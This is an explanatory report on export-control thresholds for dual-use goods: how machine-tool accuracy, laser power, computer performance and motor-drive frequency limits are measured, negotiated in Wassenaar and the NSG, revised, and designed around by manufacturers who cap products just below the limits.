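The other test conditions are strict because small disturbances can affect the result. A metre of steel grows by about 12 µm, twice the milling limit, when it warms by 1 °C. The machine and the measuring equipment must therefore stay at the same ambient temperature for 12 hours before the test and throughout it. During the wait, the slides must run through the same cycle as in the test. The measuring equipment must be at least four times as accurate as the machine is expected to be, and the mains voltage may not vary by more than 10 per cent.

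The edition of the standard matters too. ISO's *Test code for machine tools* (1997) cancelled and replaced the 1988 edition, and ISO's *Test code for machine tools* (2014) is the fourth edition. The later method counts two standard deviations on each side instead of three. On the same readings, the uncorrected slide would score

(3 + 1) − (−0.5 − 1) = 5.5 µm.

An exporter who compared this newer figure with the NSG limit would wrongly conclude that the condition was met. The NSG's July 2023 text still cites the 1988 edition, 26 years after ISO replaced it. This is awkward for manufacturers, but citing a newer edition while keeping the 6 µm limit would bring more machines under control, so NSG members would probably have to renegotiate the limit too.

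Manufacturers also quote accuracy under national standards in their brochures, which adds to the confusion. Watts and colleagues found one five-axis model advertised at 8 µm under ISO 230-2 and 4 µm under a Japanese standard. Another was advertised at 3 µm under the Japanese standard and 10 µm under a German one. They do not explain the first difference, but it could arise from quoting a total band of 8 µm as plus or minus 4 µm. Most manufacturers gave no accuracy figure, and those that did often left out the year of the standard.

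### One figure for a whole model

Testing every machine this way would be slow, so the Nuclear Suppliers Group allows a "stated" accuracy for each model if the national authority accepts it. The manufacturer selects five machines of the model, measures every linear axis on each under the 1988 standard, and averages the five results for each axis. A model with three linear axes therefore has three stated accuracies, and the model meets the accuracy condition if the best of them does.

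Suppose five milling machines of one model give these invented results for the x-axis:

5.6, 5.9, 6.2, 6.5 and 6.8 µm.

The average is 6.2 µm. If the stated figures for the other axes are worse and the machine has no more than four axes, only one of them rotary, the whole model is outside the entry. Yet two of the five machines were more accurate than the limit and would have met the condition if tested individually. Averaging can also work against the manufacturer. If every result were 0.4 µm lower, the average would be 5.8 µm and the model would be covered, including the machine that tested at 6.4 µm. Since the NSG says that stated figures "may" be used, that manufacturer seems free to test machines one by one instead.

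Five machines are a small sample. The standard deviation of these five results is about 0.47 µm, so the standard error of their average is 0.47/√5, or about 0.21 µm. If 6.2 µm were the true average for the production line, another set of five would average below 6 µm roughly one time in six. The procedure has no rule for choosing the five machines, so the national authority has to judge whether they are typical.

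The NSG partly allows for this with a band just outside the limit. If any axis of an uncontrolled milling or turning machine has a stated accuracy of 8 µm or better (6 µm for grinding machines), the manufacturer should have to reaffirm the figure every eighteen months. The example model, at 6.2 µm, falls inside the band. The procedure would not require the manufacturer of a model at 8.3 µm to measure again, even if production improved.

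### Why Wassenaar changed the measure

Before 2012, the Wassenaar Arrangement controlled all five-axis machine tools, however inaccurate they were. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), a set of slides by national officials, members then narrowed the control to high-precision machines because of technical progress and the availability of machines elsewhere. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013) gives the new limits for five-axis milling machines, which depended on the length of the slide. The limit was 3.0 µm for travel below 1 m and 4.5 µm between 1 and 2 m. For longer slides it was

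4.5 + 7 × (*L* − 2) µm,

where *L* is the travel in metres, so a 4 m slide had a limit of 18.5 µm. Long slides are harder to make accurate, and a single number would have covered small machines while releasing nearly all the large ones. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* records that members also moved the limit for turning machines and some other milling machines from 4.5 to 3.0 µm.

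Two years later, in December 2014, they replaced positioning accuracy with unidirectional positioning repeatability, which measures how closely an axis returns to a point that it always approaches from the same side. Modern Machine Shop's *How Accurate Is Your Machining Center?* compares accuracy to hitting a bull's-eye. By that analogy, a tight cluster of shots away from the centre shows good repeatability but poor accuracy. Measuring from one side also excludes the effect of slack in the drive, which makes a slide stop in slightly different places depending on its direction of travel.

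The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015), the rule that brought the change into US law, explains that positioning accuracy depends on compensation and that the new measure might close this "loophole". In the earlier example, correcting the recurring error changed the slide's accuracy from 6.5 to 3.5 µm but left its scatter, and therefore its repeatability, unchanged. The Bureau describes repeatability as the best accuracy a machine could achieve.

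The new limits for five-axis milling and turning machines were 1.1 µm for travel below 1 m, 1.4 µm for travel from 1 m to just under 4 m, and 6 µm for travel of 4 m or more. They apply to a narrower measurement than the old limits did, so the much lower figures do not necessarily mean stricter controls. In the Wassenaar Arrangement slides, Christian Eisele of the German export-control office says that members based the values on data from real machines and tried to keep the scope of control about the same.

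Even if the total number of controlled machines stayed the same, some machines could become controlled while others ceased to be. The table compares two invented five-axis milling machines with slides shorter than 1 m. The figures count two standard deviations on each side and include any correction the manufacturer offers.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Range of average deviations | −1 to +3 µm | −0.3 to +0.3 µm |
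| Standard deviation at each position | 0.2 µm | 0.5 µm |
| Positioning accuracy | 4.8 µm | 2.6 µm |
| Repeatability from one side | 0.8 µm | 2.0 µm |
| 2012 limit of 3.0 µm accuracy | Outside | Covered |
| 2014 limit of 1.1 µm repeatability | Covered | Outside |

Machine B puts the tool closer to where the program sends it. Machine A misses by more, but by nearly the same amount each time. A regulator concerned with how accurate a machine could become will worry more about A, while one concerned with how it performs on delivery will worry more about B.

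The change also made second-hand machines harder to classify, because their documents may give only an accuracy figure. The Bureau of Industry and Security suggests that a ratio of "1 to 3" between repeatability and accuracy could help. The limits roughly fit this ratio, since 3.0 µm became 1.1 µm for short slides. But dividing the accuracy figure by three would put machine A at 1.6 µm and machine B at about 0.9 µm, which would misclassify both. These machines are deliberately extreme examples, and the ratio may work well enough for ordinary ones, but it is a poor guide near a limit.

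Both measures apply to one linear axis at a time, so they omit other things that affect a finished part, such as whether the slides are square to each other and how well the rotary axes perform. Watts and colleagues surveyed US producers and distributors, and most preferred volumetric accuracy, which measures error throughout the machine's working space. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also preferred it. No volumetric standard was widely used in 2009, so the assessment compared machines by linear accuracy.

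The NSG's July 2023 text, unlike Wassenaar's, keeps positioning accuracy, the 1988 test and the rule that five axes alone are enough to make a machine subject to control, so an exporter may need two sets of measurements for one machine. The regimes also differ on machines that move the tool on a set of adjustable legs instead of stacked slides. Wassenaar deleted its control on these in 2016 because they did not match the accuracy and reliability of ordinary five-axis machines, while the NSG expressly includes them if they have five or more axes.

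### Five-axis machines from other suppliers

By 2009, a buyer who could not get a US licence for a five-axis machine could look to other suppliers. Watts and colleagues counted 45 companies making 183 models of five-axis machine in countries and territories to which US exporters needed a licence. Taiwan had 22 of the companies and China had 20, with one each in Brazil, India and Russia. Russia belongs to Wassenaar and China has belonged to the NSG since 2004, so some of these places were inside the regimes. American manufacturers exported 515 five-axis machines from 2005 to 2007, and only 12 went to China.

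The assessment concluded that China and Taiwan could produce enough milling machines of comparable quality to make the US control ineffective. It did not find enough evidence to conclude the same about grinding machines. Its finding on quantity is stronger than its finding on quality. For machines with slides shorter than 2 m, the advertised ISO accuracy figures were 8 to 12 µm for Chinese models, 8 to 10 µm for Taiwanese models and 3 to 35 µm for American ones. The ranges overlap, but the best American machines were well ahead. The accuracy comparison includes only 23 of the 112 Chinese models because it left out companies that did not name a test standard. Many of its figures came from brochures and websites.

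Watts and colleagues recommended adding an accuracy condition to the international control on five-axis machine tools, and Wassenaar added one in 2012. But its 3.0 µm limit for short slides released more machines than their evidence on foreign availability supported. They had found Chinese and Taiwanese machines at 8 µm or worse, but the limit also released machines between 3 and 8 µm, where they had shown much less foreign competition.

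More recent evidence suggests that China has gained ground but still depends on imports for the best machines. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, a review of the Chinese government's industrial plan, lists high-end machine tools among the sectors where China remains highly dependent on foreign companies. The trade publication All About Industries reports a forecast in Chinese state media that domestic suppliers will overtake imports and meet 60 per cent of demand for high-end numerically controlled machines by 2030. Bork's *Kede CNC Builds the AI Brain for China's Five-Axis Machines* describes a Chinese manufacturer that makes the machines and their controllers and sells to the aviation and defence industries.

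None of these three accounts defines "high-end" by a measured accuracy or repeatability. A Chinese machine could count towards the 60 per cent and still fall well short of Wassenaar's 1.1 µm limit, so the forecast is weak evidence of whether buyers can get equivalents of the machines that Wassenaar still controls.

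## How do governments choose and revise the numbers?

Wassenaar's members relaxed the control on five-axis machine tools in 2012 partly because buyers could get such machines elsewhere. Foreign availability is one of the criteria members are supposed to apply to every item on the dual-use list. The negotiators who set up Wassenaar approved these criteria in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) reproduces them with amendments from 2004 and 2005.

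The basic requirement is military significance. A controlled item should be a major or key element in a country's own development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities. Members also consider:

- whether suppliers outside the member states offer the item
- whether members can control its export effectively
- whether drafters can specify it clearly and objectively
- whether another regime already controls it.

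Wassenaar should not normally list an item that another regime controls, unless the extra coverage proves necessary or the two regimes have different concerns. Isostatic presses, which three regimes control, presumably fall under one of these exceptions.

The criteria help members decide whether a type of equipment belongs on the list, but they don't produce a threshold. Foreign availability comes closest, because it can show that a limit is below what outside suppliers already sell. Wassenaar also keeps a Sensitive List and a Very Sensitive List for the items most closely tied to advanced military capabilities. Under the criteria for both, members develop thresholds "on a case-by-case basis".

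Price is not a criterion, though one person Evans interviewed expected it to explain most removals from control lists. Governments can hardly control the export of a device once everybody carries one.

According to Evans, a member that wants to tighten a control has to show that the item meets all the criteria, while a member that wants to relax a control only has to show that the item fails one of them. Any member can block a change, however, so an item that fails a criterion stays on the list until all members agree to remove it.

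### How a proposal becomes a limit

The process that Evans described in 2009 takes at least a year. In winter, a government's experts choose an entry to change and fill in a thirteen-section form on the new text, the reasons for it and how it meets the criteria. They circulate the proposal in early March. National experts then meet for two weeks as the Expert Group, which handles about 60 proposals a year on average. They set up working groups for the harder proposals and finish by polling each state on its position.

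Delegations bargain over the summer and meet for another two weeks in the autumn. Whatever they agree on goes to the Plenary, an annual meeting, usually held in December, where member states decide by consensus. Under an unwritten rule, a failed proposal can remain under consideration for three years before its sponsor has to withdraw and rework it.

The 2007 proposal on fibre lasers shows the kind of information the form contains. At the time, an efficient single-mode laser in the relevant range of wavelengths needed a licence above 100 watts. The proposal would have cut that threshold to 5 watts for lasers that emit light across a very narrow range of frequencies. Its sponsor argued that these lasers had become small and efficient enough for portable weapons that dazzle people. The sponsor wrote under the heading of foreign availability that only the United States had them, and under controllability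 that they had been on sale only since October 2006.

The sponsor was trying to act before the lasers spread. A former British official told Evans that the hardest decision was often when to make a proposal. A government that moves too early is trying to control academic research, but if it waits, the knowledge may already be public.

Members bargained harder over thermal cameras in 2004. These cameras use an array of tiny detectors to form a picture from heat, and the United States wanted to control nearly all such arrays. Britain's defence ministry largely agreed, because of plans to scatter sensors with very simple arrays from aircraft to detect movement on a battlefield. But British industry was selling simple arrays in automatic doors and in devices that count shoppers. The argument came to centre on how low a camera's frame rate, the number of pictures it takes each second, had to be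 before members would release it from control.

Ordinary video runs at 30 frames a second, or 30 Hz. A US State Department official told Evans that the American position was 5 Hz, because the Defense Department would accept a still camera but not one that could show somebody throwing a grenade. The two sides narrowed their positions to 5 and 10 Hz, the Americans moved to 8, somebody held out, and they settled on 9. A consultant to the British industry gave Evans another explanation. British thermal imagers ran at 8 Hz, so the industry asked its delegation to seek 30 and said it could not go below 8.

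Both accounts may be true, and neither implies that a camera's military value changes at exactly 9 Hz. Britain was prepared to veto the proposal, and the talks lasted until the night before the Plenary. By the end, the notes to the camera entry had grown from 12 lines to 63.

### Why no limit separates civil from military buyers

A device that counts shoppers and a sensor that detects movement on a battlefield could use much the same array, so no limit on the array's performance would have exempted the first without also exempting the second. The same problem arises whenever civil and military needs overlap on the parameter that drafters have chosen.

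Suppose manufacturers of one type of laser receive 1,000 civil and 100 military orders a year from abroad, and the government wants to stop all the military ones. These figures are invented.

| Output power | Civil orders | Military orders |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 W | 500 | 2 |
| 40 W to just under 60 W | 300 | 8 |
| 60 W to just under 80 W | 150 | 20 |
| 80 W to just under 100 W | 40 | 40 |
| 100 W or more | 10 | 30 |

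If the entry covers lasers of 60 W or more, 200 civil buyers have to wait for a licence and 10 military buyers don't need one. Raising the limit to 80 W reduces the number of civil buyers who have to wait to 50, but increases the number of military buyers who don't need a licence to 30. The higher limit results in 80 errors instead of 210, but misses three times as many military orders. The government would have to require a licence for every laser to catch every military order.

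Which limit is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. If an unnecessary licence application does harm *a* and an unlicensed military sale does harm *b*, the totals are

60 W limit: 200*a* + 10*b*

80 W limit: 50*a* + 30*b*.

The 80 W limit does less harm if 150*a* is greater than 20*b*, that is, if a missed military sale is less than 7.5 times as bad as an unnecessary application. If the bands of power were very narrow, the best limit would be the power at which military orders are *a*/*b* times as common as civil ones.

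Governments have to choose *b*/*a* because it can't be measured. A government with a large laser industry and no nearby enemies will probably choose a low ratio, and one that expects to face the lasers in a war will choose a high one. The two can therefore want different limits even if they agree on every figure in the table. In practice they would also disagree about the figures, since military buyers don't identify themselves and exporters don't apply for licences for equipment below the limit.

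The model overstates both kinds of error, because most civil buyers of lasers above the limit would eventually get them, and a catch-all control might stop some of the military orders below it. The model also leaves out any changes to orders made because of where the limit is.

Adding a parameter can sometimes reduce both kinds of error at once. In 2004, members released thermal people counters under a separate note that required, among other things, a coarse view and no built-in display. The consultant told Evans that a device with such a coarse view was "fairly useless for any military application". A store doesn't need a sharp picture to count its customers, so the conditions had very little effect on civil buyers.

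### Revisions up and down

A limit that suits the market when members agree on it can soon become too low. If every civil buyer in the table wanted 20 W more the following year, a 60 W limit would cover 500 civil orders instead of 200.

In December 2022, Wassenaar's members agreed to raise one of the limits on pulsed green lasers, which manufacturers use in industrial processing, from 50 W to 80 W of average power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) brought the change into US rules in October 2023 and gave the reasons for it. Average power is the energy of each pulse multiplied by the number of pulses per second. An industrial process needs a certain energy per pulse, so working faster requires more pulses per second, which raises the average power. If a process needs half a millijoule per pulse, for example, a 50 W laser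 can fire 100,000 pulses a second and an 80 W laser can fire 160,000.

The Bureau reported that industrial users already needed more than 50 W and that several Chinese companies made 50 to 80 W green lasers. Since China is outside Wassenaar, this counts as foreign availability under the criteria. Unlike the 2012 limit for machine tools, the new limit goes only as far as the evidence of Chinese competition supports. But the Bureau also expected demand to rise above 80 W, so members may have to reconsider the limit soon.

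In the same rule, the Bureau also raised a power limit on certain semiconductor lasers from 1.5 to 2.0 W, and moved a wavelength boundary, to accommodate the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distance. It justified these changes on the grounds that lasers within the new values had limited military use.

Limits can also become stricter. In June 2002, the Australia Group lowered its control threshold for fermenters from 100 litres to 20. Fermenters are vessels for growing microorganisms and have many ordinary uses, such as making vaccines. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation amending and updating Regulation (EC) No 1334/2000* passed the change on to the EU list, along with a cut for freeze-drying equipment from 50 to 10 kg of ice. A 50-litre fermenter that met the entry's other conditions could previously leave the EU without a licence, but would need one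 under the new text.

The Commission did not explain the cut. In the model, a lower limit makes sense if governments come to believe that smaller equipment is dangerous, or to regard a missed sale as much worse than before. Either could have been true nine months after the attacks of September 2001, when bioterrorism was a prominent concern. The burden would have fallen on laboratories and small producers, whose equipment the old limit had largely left uncontrolled.

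### Computers and the MTOPS limit

Computers strained the system more than lasers did. Members revised the limit repeatedly and finally had to change what they were trying to control.

In 1991, CoCom, Wassenaar's predecessor, adopted a measure called composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The previous measure did not suit some newer designs, such as machines with very many processors. The new formula accounted for the number of processors, whether they shared memory, and the length of the numbers they handled. Evans quotes the computer engineer Gordon Bell, who complained that the result "bears no relationship to a computer or its performance on any program".

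The first limit was 12.5 MTOPS. As the Soviet Union collapsed, members began to base the limit on what was on general sale rather than on what Soviet engineers could build, so each new generation of ordinary computers created pressure to raise it. Evans charts its rise through 260, 710, 2,000, 6,500 and 28,000 MTOPS to 190,000 in 2002. By then it was about 15,000 times its original value, having doubled on average every nine or ten months. Computing power was doubling only every 18 to 24 months, so besides keeping pace with faster chips, members were removing controls on machines that would have counted as high-performance computers a few years earlier.

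Even so, the limit was often out of date. A change could take two years or more from proposal to national law, and in two years the performance of new computers would rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Delegations therefore had to guess what level of performance would be ordinary when the new limit took effect. Most of the argument was between the United States and Japan, which had the most advanced computers.

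Manufacturers doubted that any numerical limit would work. In 1993, John Gage of the computer company Sun Microsystems told a committee of the US Congress that a buyer could upgrade an uncontrolled computer past the limit with better parts from foreign suppliers. Export rules also drove customers away. The United States could require an exported computer to stay in a secure facility under constant guard, and applications could take months or years. After one such delay over a machine from the American company Cray, India developed its own version, so the United States lost the sale and faced a new competitor that its controls did not cover.

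Clusters were a more basic problem. In 1994, Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker connected 16 commercially available computers over an ordinary network to meet NASA's request for a fast computer costing less than $50,000. They called the result a Beowulf cluster. Other laboratories soon copied the design, which gave them high performance for a tenth to a third of the usual price and let them enlarge a cluster by plugging in more machines.

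A limit on each unit is much weaker when buyers can combine units to get the capability it is meant to withhold. MTOPS was meant to rate a single computer, or at most a group sold together. A hundred computers rated at 2,000 MTOPS each, about a hundredth of the 2002 limit, would together give 200,000 and exceed it, ignoring losses in the connections. Most of the equipment in earlier sections can't be combined like this. Buyers can't get an accurate lathe by combining ten inaccurate ones, or squeeze an object at 80 megapascals by combining two presses that reach 40.

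For some years, clusters were hard to build mainly because programmers had to write code that divided a problem among many machines, and few people outside high-performance computing knew how. By the early 2000s, freely available programs did much of this work. The limit still stopped foreign buyers from ordering a complete supercomputer, but a determined buyer could get the same capability by building a cluster.

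Licensing practice also caused resentment. The United States tended to argue for a low limit in Wassenaar and then allow its own companies to export much faster computers under general licences, which don't require a separate application for each sale. European governments could not do the same because their licensing rules came from EU law, which copied Wassenaar's numbers. Two delegates told Evans that members later adopted an unpublished understanding against using licensing procedures this way.

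In 2000, the US General Accounting Office collected ten alternatives to MTOPS. They included counting processors, measuring the power a computer gives off as heat, and tagging exported machines so that officials could monitor them remotely. The office noted that nobody had assessed whether the ideas were feasible and that most did not deal with clusters.

Members began to shift their attention from hardware to know-how. When they raised the hardware limit to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, they still controlled software and technology specially designed for building computers faster than the old limit of 28,000, which they raised to 75,000 in 2004. In the 2005 list review they replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance (APP), which national lists began to use in 2006.

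APP counts only calculations on 64-bit numbers, which scientific computing relies on. The exporter multiplies each processor's peak rate by a weight, which is 0.9 for vector processors (which apply one instruction to many numbers at once) and 0.3 for others, and then adds up the results. The first hardware limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, or trillion weighted operations per second. Evans describes APP as less ambitious than MTOPS. Members had wanted MTOPS to capture every computer of military significance, but they expected APP to stop only the most blatant attempts to buy a high-performance system.

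The new measure has also needed frequent revision. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security raised the limit for computer software and technology from 15 to 24 weighted teraflops. Companies could already join up to eight processors without special know-how, and the Bureau expected a single processor to reach 2 weighted teraflops within a year and 2.5 by about 2025. Eight such processors would give 16 and later 20 weighted teraflops, above the old limit but below the new one. Wassenaar's members also decided that this software and technology no longer belonged on the Sensitive List. The United States has set separate limits for AI chips since 2022.

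### Consensus since 2022

Every revision in the Wassenaar Arrangement needs Russia's agreement. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the research institute SIPRI's review of 2025, attributes the failure of several proposed additions to a Russian veto. The European Commission (2025) said the regimes had made few changes in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour after it invaded Ukraine.

Members have kept revising the lists since the invasion. At the December 2022 meeting, ten months later, they relaxed the laser limits and added a control on certain propulsion systems for ships and submersibles. They updated the lists again in 2023 and 2024, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) and *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). In 2025, besides the changes to lasers and imaging sensors, they revised entries on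 seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composites. They also removed underwater vision and light systems, which they now consider to have no military significance. The next Plenary is due in December 2026.

It is hard to tell from the published changes how much harm the veto has done, because the Wassenaar Arrangement does not publish the proposals its members rejected. Changes also differ in importance, and correcting the entry for paragliders does not make up for failing to list an important new technology.

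Governments can get around a veto on a new control more easily than a veto on a removal, because the general understanding is that they may control more than the common list requires, but not less. If one member blocks a new control, the others can still adopt it in their own laws, but if a member blocks the removal of an outdated entry or an increase in a limit that is too low, the others are supposed to keep the existing control.

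A growing number of states have added controls on items that Wassenaar members discussed but could not agree on. The EU has done this collectively: in May 2025, its member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, and the Commission included these in that year's list. The European Studies Unit (2025), at the University of Liège, describes the additions as a response to risks on which EU governments could reach unanimity but the regimes could not.

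The EU's 2026 update again combined regime decisions with extra commitments. The Brussels Times lists new entries for equipment that inspects the patterned masks used in the most advanced chipmaking, machines that clean single wafers, certain advanced computing chips, and equipment for making silicon carbide fibres, but does not separate the items agreed in the regimes from the extra ones. The update appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 19 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide for exporters by the software company AEB.

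An EU country can also act alone by adding an item to its national list and notifying the Commission. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that the Commission publishes these lists together and that other member states may then require licences for the same items. If the Netherlands listed a machine, Germany could require a licence to export it from Germany without first persuading the other EU countries to list it.

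These arrangements let governments act without Russia, but other Wassenaar members can also choose not to join and may go on selling the item without a licence. The foreign availability criterion refers only to suppliers outside Wassenaar, so governments that apply it as written could overlook competitors in other member countries.

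## Why do manufacturers build equipment just below a limit?

Once governments publish a limit, manufacturers can design to it. One of the best-documented cases is the frequency changer, also called an inverter or drive, which sets the speed of an electric motor by converting mains power to a different frequency. Mains electricity alternates at 50 or 60 cycles a second (Hz), and a simple two-pole motor on a 50 Hz supply turns at up to 3,000 revolutions a minute. At 599 Hz, a motor built for that frequency could turn almost twelve times as fast. Collins (2016), in *FAQ*, an explainer for engineers, gives machine tools as a common civilian use, since their spindles often run at 400 Hz or more.

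The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists faster drives because they can also run the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Its entry covers frequency changers that can serve as motor drives, have a multiphase output of 40 volt-amperes or more, operate at 600 Hz or more, and control frequency to better than 0.2 per cent.

Two of these conditions exempt very few industrial drives. Forty volt-amperes is roughly the power of a dim light bulb, and 0.2 per cent of 600 Hz is 1.2 Hz, an undemanding tolerance for modern electronics. The German manufacturer KEB states in *Authorisation requirement according to goods list item 3A225* that all its frequency converters meet both conditions. For a company like KEB, whether the entry covers a drive therefore depends on whether the drive reaches 600 Hz.

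### How drive makers responded in 2014

Until 2014, the US version of the entry also had a condition on harmonic distortion, which measures how far a drive's output departs from a smooth wave. The nuclear suppliers revised their entry in June 2012, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Understandings Reached at the 2005, 2012, and 2013 Nuclear Suppliers* (2014) brought the revision into US law on 7 August 2014. In a correction four weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) said that dropping the distortion condition had added "a whole class of widely used and distributed industrial equipment" to the list. It gave exporters of this equipment until February 2015 to adjust, while most other shipments affected by the rule had until September 2014. Collins dates the matching EU change to December 2014.

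A nuclear control list began to cover manufacturers' ordinary products. In Kollmorgen's *Dual Use Changes* (2014), a customer notice dated 2 December, the company announced that it would limit its AKD and Servostar drives to 599 Hz if they shipped after 15 December. It explained that the drives would otherwise become dual-use goods in the United States and the EU, and that the company or its customers might need export licences. Kollmorgen expected most customers to be unaffected. It kept a controlled version of the Servostar for those who needed higher frequencies, and offered free updates for drives already sold if the customer paid the freight.

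According to Lenze's *Motor control*, the company reduced the maximum output frequency of its i700 drive from 1,999 to 599 Hz on all devices supplied from the middle of 2015. Customers with special applications could still order the 1,999 Hz version under certain conditions. Lenze's *Dual-use regulation* explains that the company can sell the limited devices without an explicit export licence and deliver them abroad as spare parts. Three ranges in its 8400 series received the limit only in 2017.

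Some companies acted before the law changed. Danfoss' *Instruction Manual* (2014), dated 10 February, gives a limit of 590 Hz for one range and attributes it to export controls. In another manual with the same limit, Danfoss tells customers who need more to contact the company. The trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation reports that Control Techniques limited most of its drives to 550 Hz in anticipation of the new legislation, and that its Unidrive M range had had that limit since its launch in 2012. The nuclear suppliers' decision that year gave companies more than two years' notice of what national governments were likely to adopt.

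All these companies practised derating, or limiting a machine's performance below what its design could deliver. Whether derating takes a machine off the list depends on the entry's wording, as with the marine turbine whose limiter holds it to 24,000 kilowatts. The wording here favours the manufacturer because the Bureau of Industry and Security, like the nuclear suppliers, takes hardware and software constraints into account. A drive that software limits to 599 Hz can therefore fall outside the entry. The rule does not define how firm such a constraint must be, and the Bureau separately controls software designed to release the withheld performance.

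Selling a capped drive with an accurate data sheet is lawful avoidance, and the companies advertise the cap. KEB reminds customers that they may still need an authorisation because of the buyer, the destination or the intended use.

### When a cap costs less than a licence

A manufacturer gains from capping a product when the cap reduces the product's value by less than licensing would cost. The licence form is only a small part of that cost, since the Bureau estimated in 2014 that an exporter needed 58 minutes to prepare and submit one. The company also has to check the buyer, keep records and wait for a decision, and some customers will go to a competitor instead of waiting. The US entry has no exception for low-value shipments, so an inexpensive drive needs the same permission as an expensive one.

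As an example with invented figures, suppose a company exports 1,000 drives a year to destinations that require a licence. Each drive sells for €2,000 and costs €1,400 to make, leaving a profit of €600. Licensing costs an average of €90 per drive: €50 in staff time and €40 in profit lost when customers refuse to wait. Customers who need more than 599 Hz will not buy a drive capped at that frequency, but the others do not notice the cap.

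If 2 per cent of customers need the higher frequency, capping every drive loses 20 sales, or €12,000. Leaving every drive uncapped costs €90,000 in licensing. If *s* is the share of customers who need more than 599 Hz, capping is cheaper when

600*s* < 90,

that is, when *s* is below 15 per cent. Above that share the choice reverses, and the company does better to apply for licences.

Companies can also sell a capped drive as standard and keep a controlled version for customers who ask, as Kollmorgen and Lenze did. Suppose maintaining the controlled version costs €5,000 a year. The table gives the annual cost of each choice.

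| Customers who need more than 599 Hz | Cap every drive | Cap none | Sell both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | €3,000 | €90,000 | €5,450 |
| 2% | €12,000 | €90,000 | €6,800 |
| 20% | €120,000 | €90,000 | €23,000 |
| 97% | €582,000 | €90,000 | €92,300 |

Selling both versions is cheapest unless fewer than ten customers need the higher frequency or nearly all customers do. The company loses few sales and pays for licences only for the customers who need it.

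Real products fit this pattern reasonably well. Beckhoff supplies its AMP8000 drive system with a 599 Hz maximum, which it says is enough for all the distributed servo drives in the range, so the cap has almost no drawback. For its AX5000 drives, Beckhoff's *Dual Use* describes a digit in the product code that distinguishes controlled from uncontrolled versions. Kollmorgen left three obsolete high-frequency models uncapped and on the control list. It very rarely sold them any more, so redesigning them would have brought little return, and people who buy a high-frequency drive presumably want high frequencies.

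The incentive also explains why the caps are so close to 600 Hz. A drive limited to 300 Hz would fall outside the entry just as one limited to 599 Hz does, but it would lose many more customers. Danfoss and Control Techniques left larger margins, perhaps because they wanted room for error or found that few customers used frequencies that close to 600 Hz.

Governments can reduce the incentive to build below a limit by making licences easier to obtain. Germany's export-control office, BAFA, issued a general licence in December 2014 for exports of frequency changers to certain destinations. *Bekanntmachung über die Änderung der Allgemeinen Genehmigung Nr. 17 (Frequenzumwandler)* (2022) extended it to March 2023 and removed Russia from the permitted destinations. Austria has a similar licence that excludes Pakistan and a list of other countries, according to the text on the legal website JUSLINE.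 The United States goes further and requires no licence on nuclear grounds for exports to any member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group except China.

If a general licence reduced the cost in the example from €90 to €5 per drive, leaving every drive uncapped would cost €5,000. At a 2 per cent share, that would be slightly cheaper than selling both versions and less than half the cost of capping every drive. Yet Lenze introduced its cap after Germany's general licence was available. One likely reason is that the licence did not cover every destination. Another is that Lenze's customers export too, and those outside Germany could not use a German licence to re-export a drive. A customer who expects licensing costs will pay less for the drive, so the manufacturer has to count those costs as well as its own.

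It is less clear how often machine builders would need a licence. Collins tells them that the control applies to drives they have built into equipment, while Kollmorgen told its customers that drives they had already bought needed no change if they were built into larger assemblies before export. The entry can support either answer, because it covers a drive inside a machine if the drive is the machine's principal element and can feasibly be removed. This uncertainty does not arise for a drive shipped alone as a spare part, which may be why both Kollmorgen and Lenze mention spare parts.

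### Bunching

Economists who study taxes and regulation call this clustering "bunching", which occurs when people or companies adjust a number to get on the better side of a legal cut-off. *Causal Inference under Threshold Manipulation* (2025) uses the term "notch" for a cut-off where the incentive jumps from one level to another. The 600 Hz limit is a notch because the licence requirement takes effect there all at once.

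*Discretion at the Margin* (2026), a study of Colombian public procurement, shows how researchers measure bunching. Contracts above certain values have to go through more demanding procedures, which gives officials a reason to keep a contract just below the cut-off. The researchers count contracts at each value and fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out a window around the cut-off. The curve estimates how many contracts there would have been without the rule. They then calculate

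excess below = actual contracts − expected contracts

shortfall above = expected contracts − actual contracts.

As a check, they apply the same method to procedures that have no value cap, where they should find no bunching.

For drives, the curve might predict 40 models rated from 550 to 599 Hz and 60 rated from 600 to 1,000 Hz. If catalogues listed 75 and 25, there would be 35 more models than predicted in the lower range and 35 fewer in the upper range, as expected if manufacturers had capped 35 models below 600 Hz.

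Some of the best evidence that manufacturers adjust products to suit a threshold comes from cars. Under Japan's fuel-economy rules, heavier cars have an easier target, which changes in steps at set weights. A manufacturer whose car is slightly too light for the next step can add a few kilograms and face a less demanding standard. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found that cars became heavier in response. A summary in the *Working Papers* of E2e, an energy-efficiency research group, describes ten years of market data that span two changes to the rules. These changes strengthen the evidence, since clusters of cars at certain weights would not be expected to move with the rules if they reflected only buyers' tastes.

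In a draft of the paper, Ito and Sallee estimated that 10 per cent of vehicles bunched at the weight steps. They estimated that the added weight caused $1,500 of harm for each car whose weight had changed, or $700 million a year, through effects such as greater danger to others in a crash. The cars clustered just above each cut-off, not just below it, because heavier cars had an easier target. Otherwise, the carmakers' incentive is much like that of a drive maker, who also changes a secondary feature of a product to get different legal treatment.

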